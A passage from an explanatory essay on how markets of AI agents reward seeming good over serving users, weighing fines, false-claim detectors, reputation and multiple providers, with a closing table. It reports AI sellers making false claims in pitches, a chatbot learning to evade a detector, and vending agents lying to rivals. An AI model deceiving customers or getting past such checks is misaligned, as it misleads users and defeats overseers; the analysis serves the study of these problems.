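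The providers' motives matter too. A lawyer who cares about the verdict may gain by revealing the truth, but a seller who cares only about being chosen has no stake in what the customer does afterwards. El and Zou's models learned from being chosen, and the bidders won by being hired. Competing to be chosen is the same as competing to serve the user well if she can measure, before signing a contract, how well each provider would serve her. Otherwise, providers compete over how good they seem, as developers did on Chatbot Arena.

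The theorem also assumes that providers fix their behaviour in advance, which is roughly true of a model with fixed weights but less true of an agent that rewrites its instructions after every contract. Collina and colleagues call their analysis highly stylised and expect agents that change over time to need a different theory.

### Changing what wins

The obvious way to repair the market that charged for tokens is to fine mistakes too, which Pilgrim and colleagues suggest as a next experiment. A small fine wouldn't be enough. Of the invented prompts, "Show every step" uses 390 more tokens than "Give only the number" and gets 85 percentage points more of its answers right, so it earns more only if the fine for each mistake is over 390 / 0.85, or about 459 units. If customers check one answer in ten, the fine has to be ten times as high. Customers would also have to pay about 500 units per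 answer instead of 100, or the careful agents would go bankrupt with the rest.

The Llama seller would give up much less by being honest. Out of 1,000 contests, the model trained on choices and reasons wins about 559, and about 26 of its pitches contain false claims. If its company blocked those pitches and lost all those sales, the model would still win about 533, compared with 500 for a model no better than the original. If the authorities were sure to notice false claims, a fine slightly larger than the profit on a sale would make blocking worthwhile. But the company would need a good detector, and when people checked GPT-4o's verdicts on 20 pitches, it had missed two of the ten they considered misleading. If the company also trained the model to get past the detector, the model might learn tricks the detector doesn't recognise, as the booking chatbot did when it talked people out of their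 trips.

Reputation can punish dishonesty without a regulator. In *The Value of Reputation on eBay*, Paul Resnick and colleagues (2006) had an established dealer sell matched lots of old postcards, some under his usual name and some under new ones. Buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more for the lots sold under his usual name. On a £100 item, that is about £8 a sale. A lie that gains the dealer £20 once but has a one in ten chance of ruining his reputation would therefore lose him money on average if he expects to make more than about 25 further sales at that price.

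The same researchers also gave some of the new names one or two negative reviews, which had no measurable effect on what buyers would pay. The dealer was restrained because he had a reputation to lose. But a company can launch an AI agent under a new name in seconds, much as a new agent with 1,000 units replaced each bankrupt one in the arithmetic market. A penalty would have to stay with the agent's owner to have much effect.

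Agents also have to respond to one another's reputations. Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes (2024) tested this in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*. Their agents repeatedly decided how much to give to another agent, who received more than the giver lost. Before deciding, they could see how that agent had recently treated others. After each generation, the more successful half survived and passed on advice to newcomers. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, didn't reliably rise with Gemini 1.5 Flash and fell with GPT-4o. When agents could give up some of their own resources to punish others, the Claude agents did better still, but the Gemini and GPT-4o agents didn't benefit. These are old models, and Pilgrim and colleagues point out that the experiment had no neutral condition, so some of the change may have come from the way new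 agents wrote their strategies.

The vending agents had no public record of this kind. Each email went only to its recipient, so an agent that caught a rival lying could lie in return but couldn't post a public warning. A shared record of broken promises would be easy to add to such a market, though it would also help a cartel identify members who cut their prices.

| Remedy | What speaks for it | How it fails | How the failure shows |
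|---|---|---|---|
| Charge for mistakes as well as costs | Careful agents can survive | The fine is too small, or hardly anyone checks | Answers get shorter and cheaper while complaints rise |
| Block false claims before they go out | May cost few sales | The detector misses new tricks | Flagged claims disappear but refunds don't |
| Keep a public record of conduct | Works without a regulator | Offenders return under new names | Most misconduct comes from newcomers |
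| Add providers with different interests | No single provider needs to be well aligned | They share a bias, or users can't tell good advice from bad | All the providers recommend the same thing, and outside experts disagree |
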